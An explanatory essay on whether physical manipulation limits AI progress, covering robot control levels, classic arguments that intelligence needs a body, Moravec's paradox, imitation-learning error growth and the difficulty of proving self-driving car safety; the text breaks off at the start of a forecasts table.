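# Is physical manipulation a bottleneck on AI progress? The evidence from vehicles, robots and laboratories

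## What would it mean for the physical world to be a bottleneck on AI?

AI systems mostly do work that requires only a computer, such as writing text and software, producing images and proving theorems. A growing number also operate physical equipment, including cars, robot arms and laboratory pumps and pipettes. Forecasters disagree about how much this physical work matters. Some expect AI progress to slow once it depends on moving real objects. Others expect that a capable enough model will learn to control motors and instruments much as earlier models learned to use web browsers, with some effort but no long delay.

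Roboticists call the handling of objects "manipulation". The lecture slides *Introduction to Robotics Manipulation* (Duan, 2026) quote several definitions by the roboticist Matt Mason, including "an agent's control of its environment through selective contact". Gripping, pouring and screwing on a lid all qualify. Driving is a borderline case because a car is meant to touch only the road, but a driverless car shares a robot arm's basic problem of turning camera images into safe motion.

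A bottleneck is an input so scarce that it sets the pace of a whole process, and adding more of the other inputs helps little. Suppose every experiment in a laboratory takes one idea and one day at the bench. With $I$ ideas and $B$ bench-days a week, the laboratory finishes $\min(I, B)$ experiments a week. If it has ten ideas and five bench-days, it finishes five experiments, and it would still finish five if a model supplied ten thousand ideas. Real cases are rarely this strict, because better ideas can make each bench-day more useful, and the gain from automating part of a process depends on how much of the work stays slow. A task can also be very hard without being a bottleneck, if it isn't holding up the rest of the work.

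### Three claims behind one word

"The physical world is a bottleneck on AI" can mean at least three things, and arguments often shift between them. The need claim is that a system cannot become generally intelligent without a body. The connection claim is that getting a capable model to operate hardware well is technically hard. The pace claim is that physical work limits how fast AI abilities, or their effects, can grow.

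In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a strong version of the connection claim. He argues that the current kind of humanoid robot will not become dexterous however many hundreds of millions of dollars investors put into its training, and notes that AI researchers have been working on robot arms and hands for over 65 years. *When Bits Hit Atoms*, an essay on the slowness of hardware, supply chains and data collection, makes a strong version of the pace claim. It argues that wherever a problem touches reality, "that touchpoint will always become the bottleneck". "Always" is too strong, because a bank that posts paper statements touches reality, but printing them does not limit the pace of banking. The opposite view also depends on an assumption. *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling* discusses a thought experiment in which artificial scientists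 speed themselves up until an hour of their work yields a century of progress, and points out that this follows only if the supply of reasoning alone sets the pace of science.

Any one of the claims can be true while the other two are false:

- Imagine that no model properly understands cause and effect until it has spent time pushing real objects around. Suppose also that any model can run any cheap robot through a standard plug, and that a thousand robots can gather the experience in a week for all later models to copy. Only the need claim is true here. The body is necessary, but connecting it is easy and nobody waits long for it.
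- Imagine a model that became generally intelligent from text and video alone and is hopeless with a robot hand. People do its handling, as fast as it asks and for little money. Only the connection claim is true.
- Imagine a bodiless model that breeds wheat. It chooses the crosses brilliantly, and the robots under its control sow and harvest without a mistake, but the wheat still takes months to ripen. Only the pace claim is true.

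The pace claim also has two parts, one about AI abilities and one about their effects, and a forecaster can accept the second while rejecting the first. Physical work might hold back the growth of abilities, for instance if better models had to wait for new chip factories. Or abilities might grow quickly while their effects on medicine or house-building arrive slowly, because trials take years and houses have to be physically built.

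### The working parts of a robot

A robot needs sensors to take measurements and actuators to move. ISO (2021), the international standards body's vocabulary of robotics, defines an actuator as a mechanism that converts electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic or other energy into motion of the robot. Electric motors are the usual kind. Brakes do the same job in a car, as do pumps in a laboratory. Some sensors measure the robot itself, such as the encoder that measures the angle of a joint. Others, such as cameras and force sensors, measure its surroundings or its contact with them. The device at the end of a robot's arm is called its end effector. It is usually a gripper or a hand, but it can also be a tool such as a welding gun.

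Degrees of freedom are the independent ways in which a machine can move. A loose object in space has six, three for where it is and three for how it is turned. Roboticists commonly count one for every joint of an arm, so an arm with seven joints has seven. (The draft of the next edition of the vocabulary, ISO (2025), advises against using the term for robots at all, because people confuse it with axes. The field uses it anyway.)

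A robot's policy is the rule that maps what it senses to what it does next, and today it is often a trained neural network. Most policies work in a closed loop, in which the robot repeatedly acts, measures the result and corrects. An open-loop robot would play back a fixed sequence of movements whether or not the object it was handling was still there. Correction matters even in an empty room, because a robot's body doesn't execute commands perfectly. *HWAM* (2026), which describes a control system for humanoid robots, notes that the posture a policy commands can differ from the posture the body reaches, and its design sends the measured posture back to the policy.

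Engineers commonly train a policy in one of two ways. The first is to train the network to match demonstrations, which are recordings of somebody doing the task well. Engineers often collect these by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance in real time, as bomb-disposal crews and some surgeons do. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts its policy to make the rewarded actions more likely.

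A language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and, in recent models, images. After this training, it can answer questions, write programs and plan. Its training data contains many descriptions of mugs but little or no record of the forces involved in lifting one.

Robot results are mostly reported as success rates, the share of attempts in which the robot completed the whole task. A success rate can be low even when the robot is reliable at each step. If a task has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the task in only about 60% of attempts ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), provided the steps fail independently. Some researchers therefore report progress scores, which give credit for partly completing the task. A robot with a progress score of 80% may complete the whole task in far fewer than 80% of attempts.

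### Picking up a mug, at five levels

"The model controls the robot" can describe very different arrangements. They differ in the control interface, which is the level at which the model commands the robot. Suppose a person asks a kitchen robot for the blue mug by the sink. The robot has a camera, one arm with seven joints, and a two-fingered gripper.

At the level of *instruction*, the language model issues one sentence, such as "pick up the blue mug". It has to decide which object the person meant and whether fetching it is sensible. A separate robot policy does the rest. This is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network trained on robot data to map camera images and an instruction to robot motions. The language model's job is easy, but it gives the model little influence. Suppose the model infers from the picture that the mug's handle is cracked and that the robot should grip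 the rim instead. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* that such an inference is wasted if the policy cannot follow a command that specifies where to grasp.

One level down, the model gives *subgoals*, such as reaching for the mug, closing the gripper on the rim and lifting. It must choose their order, judge from the camera whether each step has worked, and decide what to do if the mug slips. The robot policy still works out every movement. In *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026), the upper policy determines which subtask is appropriate at the moment and the lower one determines how to execute it. The upper part can be fairly slow. In *Atomic Motion Coordinate for Language-Steerable and Force-Responsive Manipulation* (2026), a small language model checks the scene once a second and either keeps the current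 subtask or picks another from a fixed list. Chen and colleagues also train their policy on finer commands, such as "move left" or a point in the camera image, so the boundary between this level and the next is blurry.

Below that, the model sets a *target position of the hand*. This takes six numbers, three for the gripper's location and three for its orientation, plus a command to open or close the fingers. The model needs the mug's position in three dimensions, either by working it out from the image or by getting it from separate vision software, and it has to choose a grip that will hold. Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Robotic Manipulation* (2020), break the job into a short series of poses. For the mug, the open gripper first moves to a point just above the rim, so that it doesn't knock the mug over. It then comes down with one finger inside the mug and one outside, closes, and rises.

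The arm's motors turn joints, so it can't use those six numbers directly. Software called an inverse kinematics solver computes joint angles that put the hand where the model specified. Because the arm has seven joints and only six numbers to match, it usually has infinitely many solutions (your elbow can swing while your hand stays still on a table), so the solver must also pick one. A motion planner then finds a route that avoids the tap. In *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), language models control robots by calling tools like these, which handle collisions and the limits of the arm's reach.

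At the level of the *joint command*, there is no solver, so the model itself must supply seven angles and a gripper setting at each step along the path to the mug. According to *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a policy that outputs joint positions must learn the geometry of its arm implicitly, which makes learning harder, but it avoids the solver's failures. The solver can fail near certain postures, where a small straight movement of the hand requires a joint to spin extremely fast. The policy doesn't have to compute each command separately, and Feng and colleagues train theirs to predict 60 at a time, which covers two seconds of motion.

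A controller inside the robot still does a good deal at this level. It subtracts the angle that the sensor reports from the angle that the model ordered, and from this gap, $e$, it computes a torque $\tau$, or turning force, for the joint. Tedrake gives the standard rule, which in terms of $e$ comes to:

$$\tau = k_p\,e + k_d\,\dot{e} + k_i \int e\,dt$$

If the elbow should be at 90 degrees and is at 87, the first term pushes it in proportion to the gap. The second term responds to $\dot{e}$, the rate at which the gap is changing, and damps the motion. The third builds up while the gap persists, as it might when the weight of the mug pulls the arm slightly low. The constants $k_p$, $k_d$ and $k_i$ set the strength of each response.

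At the lowest level, the model commands *motor torques* directly. It has to account for gravity, friction and the weight of the mug, and correct itself typically hundreds of times a second. Only the electronics that regulate current sit below this level. In an ideal motor, torque is proportional to current, but Tedrake explains that this seldom helps in practice because most arms use small motors with large gear reductions, often around 100 to 1, and the gears add friction, vibration and slack that are very hard to model. Most arms on the market therefore accept joint positions and offer no torque control. Even the torque-controlled arm in his course adds its own gravity compensation to the user's commands. Robot learning researchers also mostly avoid this level, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the number of quantities involved and the amount of data that training would require.

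So a model could be excellent at producing instructions and useless at producing joint commands. The connection claim could then be true for joint commands but false for instructions. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* expects roughly this split from very large models that simulate the physical world. It describes help with planning and coarse movement as much easier to imagine than help with fine motor control.

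### What would count as evidence

A video of a robot fumbling with a shirt is relevant to the connection claim. It isn't evidence that minds need bodies, and it shows very little about how fast AI will improve.

The need claim would be much weaker if a system with no body, and no training on robot data, matched people across the whole range of intellectual work, including questions about unfamiliar physical situations. It would be stronger if bodiless systems kept failing at something that experience with a body fixed but more text, video and computing power did not. Counting manual skill as part of general intelligence makes the need claim true by definition, so no experiment could test it.

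The best test of the connection claim would give a general-purpose model a robot it had never encountered, with the documentation and little or no extra training, and compare its success rate with that of a person teleoperating the same robot through the same cameras. If the person succeeds and the model fails, the hardware was adequate and the problem was control, which supports the claim. If both fail, the fault may lie in the robot's hand, sensors or battery. The *Financial Times* commentary *AI does not mean the robots are coming* stresses such hardware limits, including the trade-off between a humanoid's battery life and its bulk, and argues that a revolution in AI would not remove them. A model that matched the human operator on many tasks and several unfamiliar robots would be strong evidence against the claim. Any such result should be reported with the control interface used, because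 Fu and colleagues found that success rates fall when designers remove the ready-made commands.

Testing the pace claim requires evidence about time. The claim gains support when faster or cheaper thinking does not make a project finish sooner, because everyone is waiting for a reaction, a delivery or a building. It loses support if AI abilities keep growing quickly with little increase in physical work, or if models reduce the physical work needed by simulating experiments or choosing more informative ones. Clumsy robots do not settle the question, because people can do the manual work. It then matters whether there are enough people, and whether the delay comes from their work or from what they are waiting for.

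## Does intelligence need a body?

Several thinkers have argued that intelligence needs a body, but not all of their arguments require the same kind of body. A camera would be enough for some of the arguments, while others require limbs as well.

### The original arguments

Alan Turing (1950) ended his paper on whether machines can think by suggesting two ways to start. Engineers could begin with a very abstract activity such as chess, or they could buy a machine the best sense organs available and teach it English the way adults teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing didn't know which was right and thought people should try both. He wasn't too concerned about whether the machine had legs or eyes, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education works as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions.

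Helen Keller's life shows that a mind can develop without sight and hearing, but not that it can do so without a body. Keller could touch and move, and her teacher taught her words by spelling them into her hand.

In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, made the body a requirement. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. All intelligent behaviour depends on recognising patterns, such as a melody or a spoken sentence.
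2. People recognise a pattern by expecting a whole, and the expectation shapes how they perceive the parts. A haze on an apple looks like dust if you think the apple is wax, and like moisture if you think it is fresh.
3. These expectations are bodily skills. To feel silk as silk, you have to know how to move your hand over it.
4. A digital computer has no such skills. It must take in each detail explicitly and build the whole out of the parts.
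5. So a digital computer cannot recognise complex patterns, and cannot be intelligent.

Dreyfus did not think wheels and a robot arm would help, because the computer inside would still work from explicit details. He objected to digital computing as much as to the lack of a body.

Some of Dreyfus's best evidence came from speech recognition. The machines of the time could tell apart somewhere between 20 and 100 sound patterns before progress stalled, because people hear the same sound differently depending on the meaning they expect. Dreyfus thought further progress towards a machine that takes dictation was unlikely. Phones now take dictation, though they run on digital chips and have no hands. He was right about step 2, because modern speech recognisers use the rest of the sentence to work out each word. But the argument fails at step 4, because a neural network on a digital computer can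 learn such expectations from recordings.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could mean anything to the machine itself. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each meaningless string of characters leads only to more meaningless strings. Harnad thought this was impossible, and concluded that words must ultimately get their meaning from something other than words.

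He also sketched a solution. The learner first forms copies of what reaches the senses, which is enough to tell two horses apart. From many examples, it then picks out the features that distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them, and attaches the name "horse". It learns "stripes" in the same way. It can then learn "zebra" from a verbal definition alone, as a horse with stripes, and could recognise a zebra without having seen one before. So only a basic set of words has to connect directly to the senses, and the rest connect through definitions built from those words.

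Harnad suggested that a neural network could pick out the features if it received sensory images along with their names. Engineers now do something close to this when they train models on captioned photographs, which requires a camera but no robotic arm. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also notes that Harnad aimed his problem only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. The philosopher John Searle argued against both symbolic AI and neural networks with his Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person answers Chinese messages by following rules without understanding the language.

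*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still raises the grounding objection against text, which it describes as ungrounded just as other symbols are. But text offers more than the dictionary example suggests. A dictionary contains definitions, whereas the writing on the internet also records what people did with horses, what went wrong and what they tried next. Models trained on text alone learned to translate and to answer questions, so if Harnad was predicting what such a system could do, he was largely wrong. It is harder to say whether the words mean anything to the system. Harnad's behavioural test was whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A text-only model can't identify a horse because it can't see one, but a model that accepts photographs can at least be tested this way.

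In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which states that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world. He concluded that building such a system requires sensors and actuators, and that "typed input and output are no longer of interest".

Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans from people's desks. The part of Herbert that found cans did not signal the arm when it found one. Instead, the arm started searching when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped moving. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. Brooks argued that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot that keeps looking at the desk doesn't need to store a description of it.

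Herbert is good evidence that a robot can manage with less internal description than people had assumed, but weak evidence about systems that aren't robots. Brooks supported the general claim with an argument from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reason are "rather simple" once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to survive.

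He considered the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and engineers can start there. He answered that robots built on symbols performed worse than his own. That may be true, but it only covers robots. The order of events in evolution also doesn't show that intelligence requires the early stages. Evolution had to begin with creatures that could feed themselves, a constraint that doesn't apply to computers because people supply their electricity.

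Brooks said that evidence should decide whether the hypothesis is true. He is still interested in the idea, and recently posted the full text of a paper he wrote in 2011 on the case for embodied intelligence (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox. His later essay *The Universal Robot* gives an example from the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Their reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but their best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

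Dreyfus quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who had expected machines to match a flexible central nervous system long before they matched flexible senses, hands or legs. Dreyfus also repeats a rumour that an elaborate robot arm built by 1965 had yet to be programmed to move at all.

The paradox is about difficulty, so it supports the connection claim rather than the need claim. If anything, the early reasoning programs count slightly against the need claim, because they produced their results without hands.

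People now use the phrase "Moravec's paradox" for two different ideas. The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* suggests that Moravec originally meant that reasoning requires little computation and that perception and movement require a great deal. The popular version is that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa.

The evidence for the general rule is weak. In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Measuring the brightness of an image and playing tic-tac-toe are easy for both people and computers, while predicting stock prices is hard for both. Researchers rarely discuss such tasks because the easy ones are boring and work on the hard ones is making no progress. They discuss football, which is easy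 for people and hard for robots, and searching the web, which is hard for people and easy for computers. Anyone who looks only at tasks like these will see a strong inverse relationship between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines, whether or not one exists across all tasks.

This selection effect is enough to reject the slogan, but it doesn't explain why robots needed hours to pick up blocks while a program next door did college-level reasoning.

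Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are not yet good at abstract thought, so it seems harder than it is.

One problem is that the genome has no room for a billion years of experience. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, compares it with the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which would take up 100 terabytes at one byte each. He puts the genome's 3 billion or so base pairs at roughly 400 megabytes. Even at two bits per pair, which would make it 750 megabytes, the genome is far too small to specify the strength of each connection. It can supply the layout of the brain, a way of learning and some instincts, and the child has to learn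 the rest.

Erdil keeps an amended version of the evolutionary story. Natural selection had the most time to improve the brain's learning methods, and selection pressure was strongest, for skills that are both old and valuable for survival, such as seeing and moving. He adds training data as a separate factor, and expects AI to master a task sooner if it can train on far more examples than a person encounters in a lifetime.

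Either factor would explain why chatbots arrived before household robots. Language is new in evolutionary terms and there is a huge amount of text, while movement is old and recordings of robots moving are scarce. Recognising objects by sight helps separate the two factors, because it is an old skill with plenty of data. On the evolutionary account it should be among the hardest skills to reproduce, and for decades it was, but AI performance improved sharply around 2012. Narayanan attributes this to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, once researchers could run it on graphics chips, and adds that the main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s. Large collections of labelled photographs had also become available by 2012.

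Writing is a very recent skill, but AI has not deciphered several ancient scripts that survive in only a small number of inscriptions. This example and the earlier one can't settle the matter, but both suggest that data matters more than the age of a skill. Moravec's claim fits the evidence better if he meant computation, since perception did need a lot of it, and object recognition improved when computation became cheap.

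### A child's eyes and a model's text

If children learn most of what they know after birth, the amount of data they get matters. Erdil thinks current AI systems use much more data than a brain does. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, has argued nearly the opposite.

In a version that he posted in 2024, LeCun took a language model trained on $10^{13}$ tokens (words or pieces of words) at two bytes each:

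$$10^{13} \times 2 = 2 \times 10^{13}\ \text{bytes}$$

For the child, he assumed 16,000 waking hours by the age of four, and two million optic nerve fibres carrying about ten bytes a second each:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

By this count, the child has taken in over 50 times as much data by eye as the model has by reading.

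The result depends heavily on the rate per fibre. In talks by early 2025, LeCun was using about one byte a second, which lowers the estimate of what the child sees to $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. His estimate for text had also grown, to about $3 \times 10^{13}$ tokens at three bytes each, or $9 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. The two amounts were now roughly equal, where the child's had been fifty times larger. The comparison still shows that all that text is no larger than what one small child sees, but it can't support a precise ratio.

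Some bytes are also more informative than others. At the 2024 rate, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 72 gigabytes and learns almost nothing. A sentence that gives the boiling point of mercury takes up fewer than 100 bytes and tells the reader something they would otherwise have to measure. LeCun replies that repetition in visual data is useful, because a learner can only discover structure where one part of the data helps to predict another. This is reasonable, but it makes his argument depend on how much structure the data contains, which a count of bytes doesn't measure.

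People who are blind from birth are a bigger problem for his argument. They receive none of this visual data yet grow up as intelligent as anyone else, which makes it hard to believe that general intelligence depends on a petabyte of video. They do have touch, hearing and movement, so their intelligence doesn't show that a body is unnecessary.

Turing noticed the same imbalance between seeing and thinking but drew the opposite conclusion. He believed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions and only a very small part for higher thought. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than $10^9$ bits to hold its own in conversation, "at any rate against a blind man". That estimate, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, was much too low. A language model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1,600 times as much. Still,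 leaving out most visual information turned out to be a workable way to build a machine that can talk.

Needing visual data is also different from needing a body, because a camera on a tripod can collect such data and anyone can download videos. LeCun himself proposes training models on video to predict what will happen next, and he left Meta around the end of 2025 to pursue this at a new company. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in a November 2025 essay that language models lack grounding in physical reality and that AI needs "spatial intelligence". Her company, World Labs, builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes. Both think that text is not enough, but neither research programme requires a model to have hands before it can start learning.

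Erdil thinks the brain's advantage lies in its algorithms. He estimates that it performs the equivalent of $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ calculations a second, or $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ over the roughly one billion seconds before the age of 30. He thinks current frontier systems match or exceed that total. If he is right, and people still learn some things faster, AI may need better learning algorithms rather than a body.

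### What models without bodies have done

In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before car repair, plumbing and surgery. That order has held so far. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which met the gold-medal standard. By late 2026, the strongest models were working on research-level mathematics and writing and testing software for hours at a time. They also carried out well-defined research tasks, although people still mostly chose the questions and judged the answers. These models work through typed input and output, plus some images, and are the kind of system Brooks dismissed in 1990.

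Someone who thinks intelligence needs a body can reply that mathematics and programming are special, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, which gives a model fast and accurate feedback on millions of attempts. Narayanan makes this point about reasoning in general. In January 2026 he called reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law and science "very much unsolved", and the later results in mathematics don't refute him about law. But he suggests that the reasons are a lack of feedback and the limits of existing knowledge, and a robot arm wouldn't help a model learn which of its legal arguments was good.

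Another reply is that the models got their understanding from people who have bodies. This is true, since nearly all their training data comes from people who could see, walk and pick things up. It is Harnad's zebra example on a much larger scale. But this reply is incompatible with the strong version of the need claim, that the system must have a body of its own. If a system can inherit understanding through text and pictures, then bodies were needed at some point in producing the data, as they were for the books in a library.

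The record is strong evidence against this strong version. Dreyfus, Harnad and Brooks each gave a reason why a bodiless digital system should fail at language or reasoning, and such systems now do a great deal of both. This doesn't completely refute the claim, because no bodiless model has yet matched people across the whole range of intellectual work. Someone can still hold that the remaining work requires a body, but they would need to say which work, and why the same argument didn't apply to dictation or algebra, which bodiless systems already do.

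Results in mathematics are little evidence against the weaker claim that some physical knowledge comes only from acting. For example, you can't tell whether a sealed carton is full by looking at it, so somebody has to lift or push it. Some of this knowledge is easy to pass on, because a person can weigh the carton and report the result. It is much harder to describe what the fingers do when the carton starts to slip, and a video doesn't show the forces. But a robot could record those forces, and other robots could train on the recording. So even if somebody must act to get the knowledge, a model may be able to learn it without acting itself.

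## Why did self-driving cars take so long?

Engineers had little trouble with a car's controls. The Week's *Tech leaders promised we'd be riding in driverless vehicles by now* describes an experimental car that drove down Broadway in Manhattan by remote control in 1925 until it hit another vehicle. In the 1950s the Radio Corporation of America built a prototype highway with embedded wires that could control a car's steering and speed. Officials balked at the price of up to $200,000 per lane-mile.

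Driving also requires very few commands. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia, reduces each action to two numbers, the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path, ten times a second. The robot arm reaching for a mug needed seven joint angles and a gripper setting. By 2007 a Carnegie Mellon University car, which ABC17 News calls primitive, had won a Pentagon race for self-driving vehicles. In 2010 Google announced that its prototypes were driving safely on roads around San Francisco, according to a timeline by Quartz. The actuators can't explain the delay since then. The hard part was getting the car to choose the right two numbers almost every time, and then showing that it did.

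### How a learned driver works

Engineers traditionally split driving into stages. Perception software turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning software picks a path, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van. The perception stage detects the cyclist 20 metres away, moving at walking pace, close to the kerb. The prediction stage gives a high probability that the cyclist will swing out around the van, so the planning stage slows the car. If the car passes too close anyway, engineers can check which stage failed. But each stage passes on only what its designers thought to include. If the cyclist glances over their shoulder and the perception stage's output has no entry for glances,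 the planning stage can't take the glance into account.

Many companies have therefore moved towards end-to-end driving, in which jointly trained neural networks map the camera images straight to the car's motion, so nobody has to decide in advance which details matter. These networks learn mostly by imitating human drivers. Nvidia's team, for example, had 80,000 hours of recorded driving from 25 countries. But *Alpamayo-R1* describes end-to-end systems as fragile in rare and dangerous situations, where the recordings contain few examples to copy.

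### Why copying good drivers is not enough

A network trained to imitate human drivers learns what they do in the situations they encounter. Good drivers rarely drift half a metre towards the kerb, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover. When the network makes a small steering mistake, it ends up in a situation slightly different from those in its training data. This makes another mistake more likely, which would take it even further from the situations it was trained on.

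Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. (Drew Bagnell later co-founded the self-driving company Aurora.) Suppose a drive has $T$ steps, and at each step the network has a probability $\epsilon$ of choosing wrongly in the situations that the expert meets. If every mistake were self-contained, the network would make about $\epsilon T$ of them. In the worst case it never recovers from the first. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition: the first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils that step and all the later ones. The expected number of spoiled steps is then

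$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon T^2 \quad \text{when } \epsilon T \text{ is small.}$$

If mistakes don't affect later decisions, a network that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong will average 0.06 wrong decisions in a one-minute drive. In the worst case, where one mistake makes every later decision wrong, it will average about 18. Doubling the drive to two minutes doubles the first average to 0.12 and roughly quadruples the second to 69.

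The remedy is to collect corrections. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets itself into.
3. Have the expert label each of these with the action they would have taken.
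4. Add the labelled situations to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

The policy now learns from the kinds of trouble it gets into itself. After enough rounds, its total penalty for driving errors exceeds the expert's by at most about $uT\epsilon_N$. Here $T$ is the length of the drive, $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could reach on all the situations collected, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra penalty grows only in proportion to $T$.

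An expert can recover from drifting towards the kerb, but not from pulling out in front of a truck. When a mistake can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the improved guarantee disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, even a learner that can question the expert does no better than one that only copies.

Step 2 is also much safer and faster in a game than on a road. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no harm. A car company has to test a flawed driving system in traffic, with a person ready to take over, and can collect corrections only in real time. Simulators can avoid these problems to the extent that they are accurate. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports a 48.9% improvement in driving performance from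 reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the model's actions affected the situations it faced next. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests that copying alone still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

### The long tail

The "long tail" is the set of situations that are each rare but together common, such as a mattress sliding off a truck or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of strange situation, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. It will then meet something strange every 1,000 miles. After 10 million miles of testing, a fleet will have had about 10,000 strange encounters but will have seen fewer than a tenth of the kinds. The next encounter has a 90% chance of being a kind that is new to the fleet.

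This is why a car can give a flawless demonstration and still be years from working without a driver. Elon Musk made this point in January 2026, when Nvidia launched a system that competes with Tesla's. Eastern Eye's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo AI platform for self-driving cars, partners with Mercedes* quotes him as saying that reaching 99% is easy but that it is "super hard to solve the long tail". Musk had a commercial reason to talk down a rival, but the arithmetic supports his point.

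More recordings of ordinary driving may not help much either. When Nvidia's researchers increased a small model's training data from 100,000 video clips to 500,000, the average error in its predicted path fell from 1.016 metres to 0.880. Increasing the data to two million clips only reduced the error to 0.874 metres. The researchers kept the number of training steps fixed, so a larger model trained for longer might have gained more. The average also covers mostly ordinary driving, so it is a poor measure of how the model handles rare hazards such as a mattress in the road.

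### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Rare events also make a safe car hard to recognise. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, a study from the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles of test driving it would take. People in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so let $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. A car with exactly this death rate would cover $n$ miles without a death with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the car is no worse than people, this probability has to be 5% or less:

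$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles.}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, according to a RAND illustration quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. At the time of the study, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles, according to a RAND statement by Paddock quoted in Fortune (2016).

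A car exactly as safe as human drivers would pass this test only 5% of the time, and a car with half the human death rate would pass only about 22% of the time ($0.05^{0.5} \approx 0.22$). A single death raises the requirement to around 435 million miles. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes even more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of five billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement, though it criticises the statistics behind this and similar estimates as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Software updates make testing harder, because engineers have to decide whether miles driven by the old version still count.

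But deaths take the longest to measure. Fortune reports 2.29 million injuries on US roads in 2013, over about three trillion miles. At that rate, the same formula requires only about four million miles without an injury. Companies could gather useful evidence on lesser crashes much earlier, and they did not wait for 275 million miles before carrying passengers. In 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Validation still caused delays. In 2019 Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, postponed its driverless launch in San Francisco beyond the end of the year to drive more test miles, according to Emerj.

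### What the industry expected

The forecasts below come from Quartz and from retrospectives by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Pushing Pixels (*Hindsight 2021*, 2021) and The NESS (*Where's My Self-Driving Car?*, 2021).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
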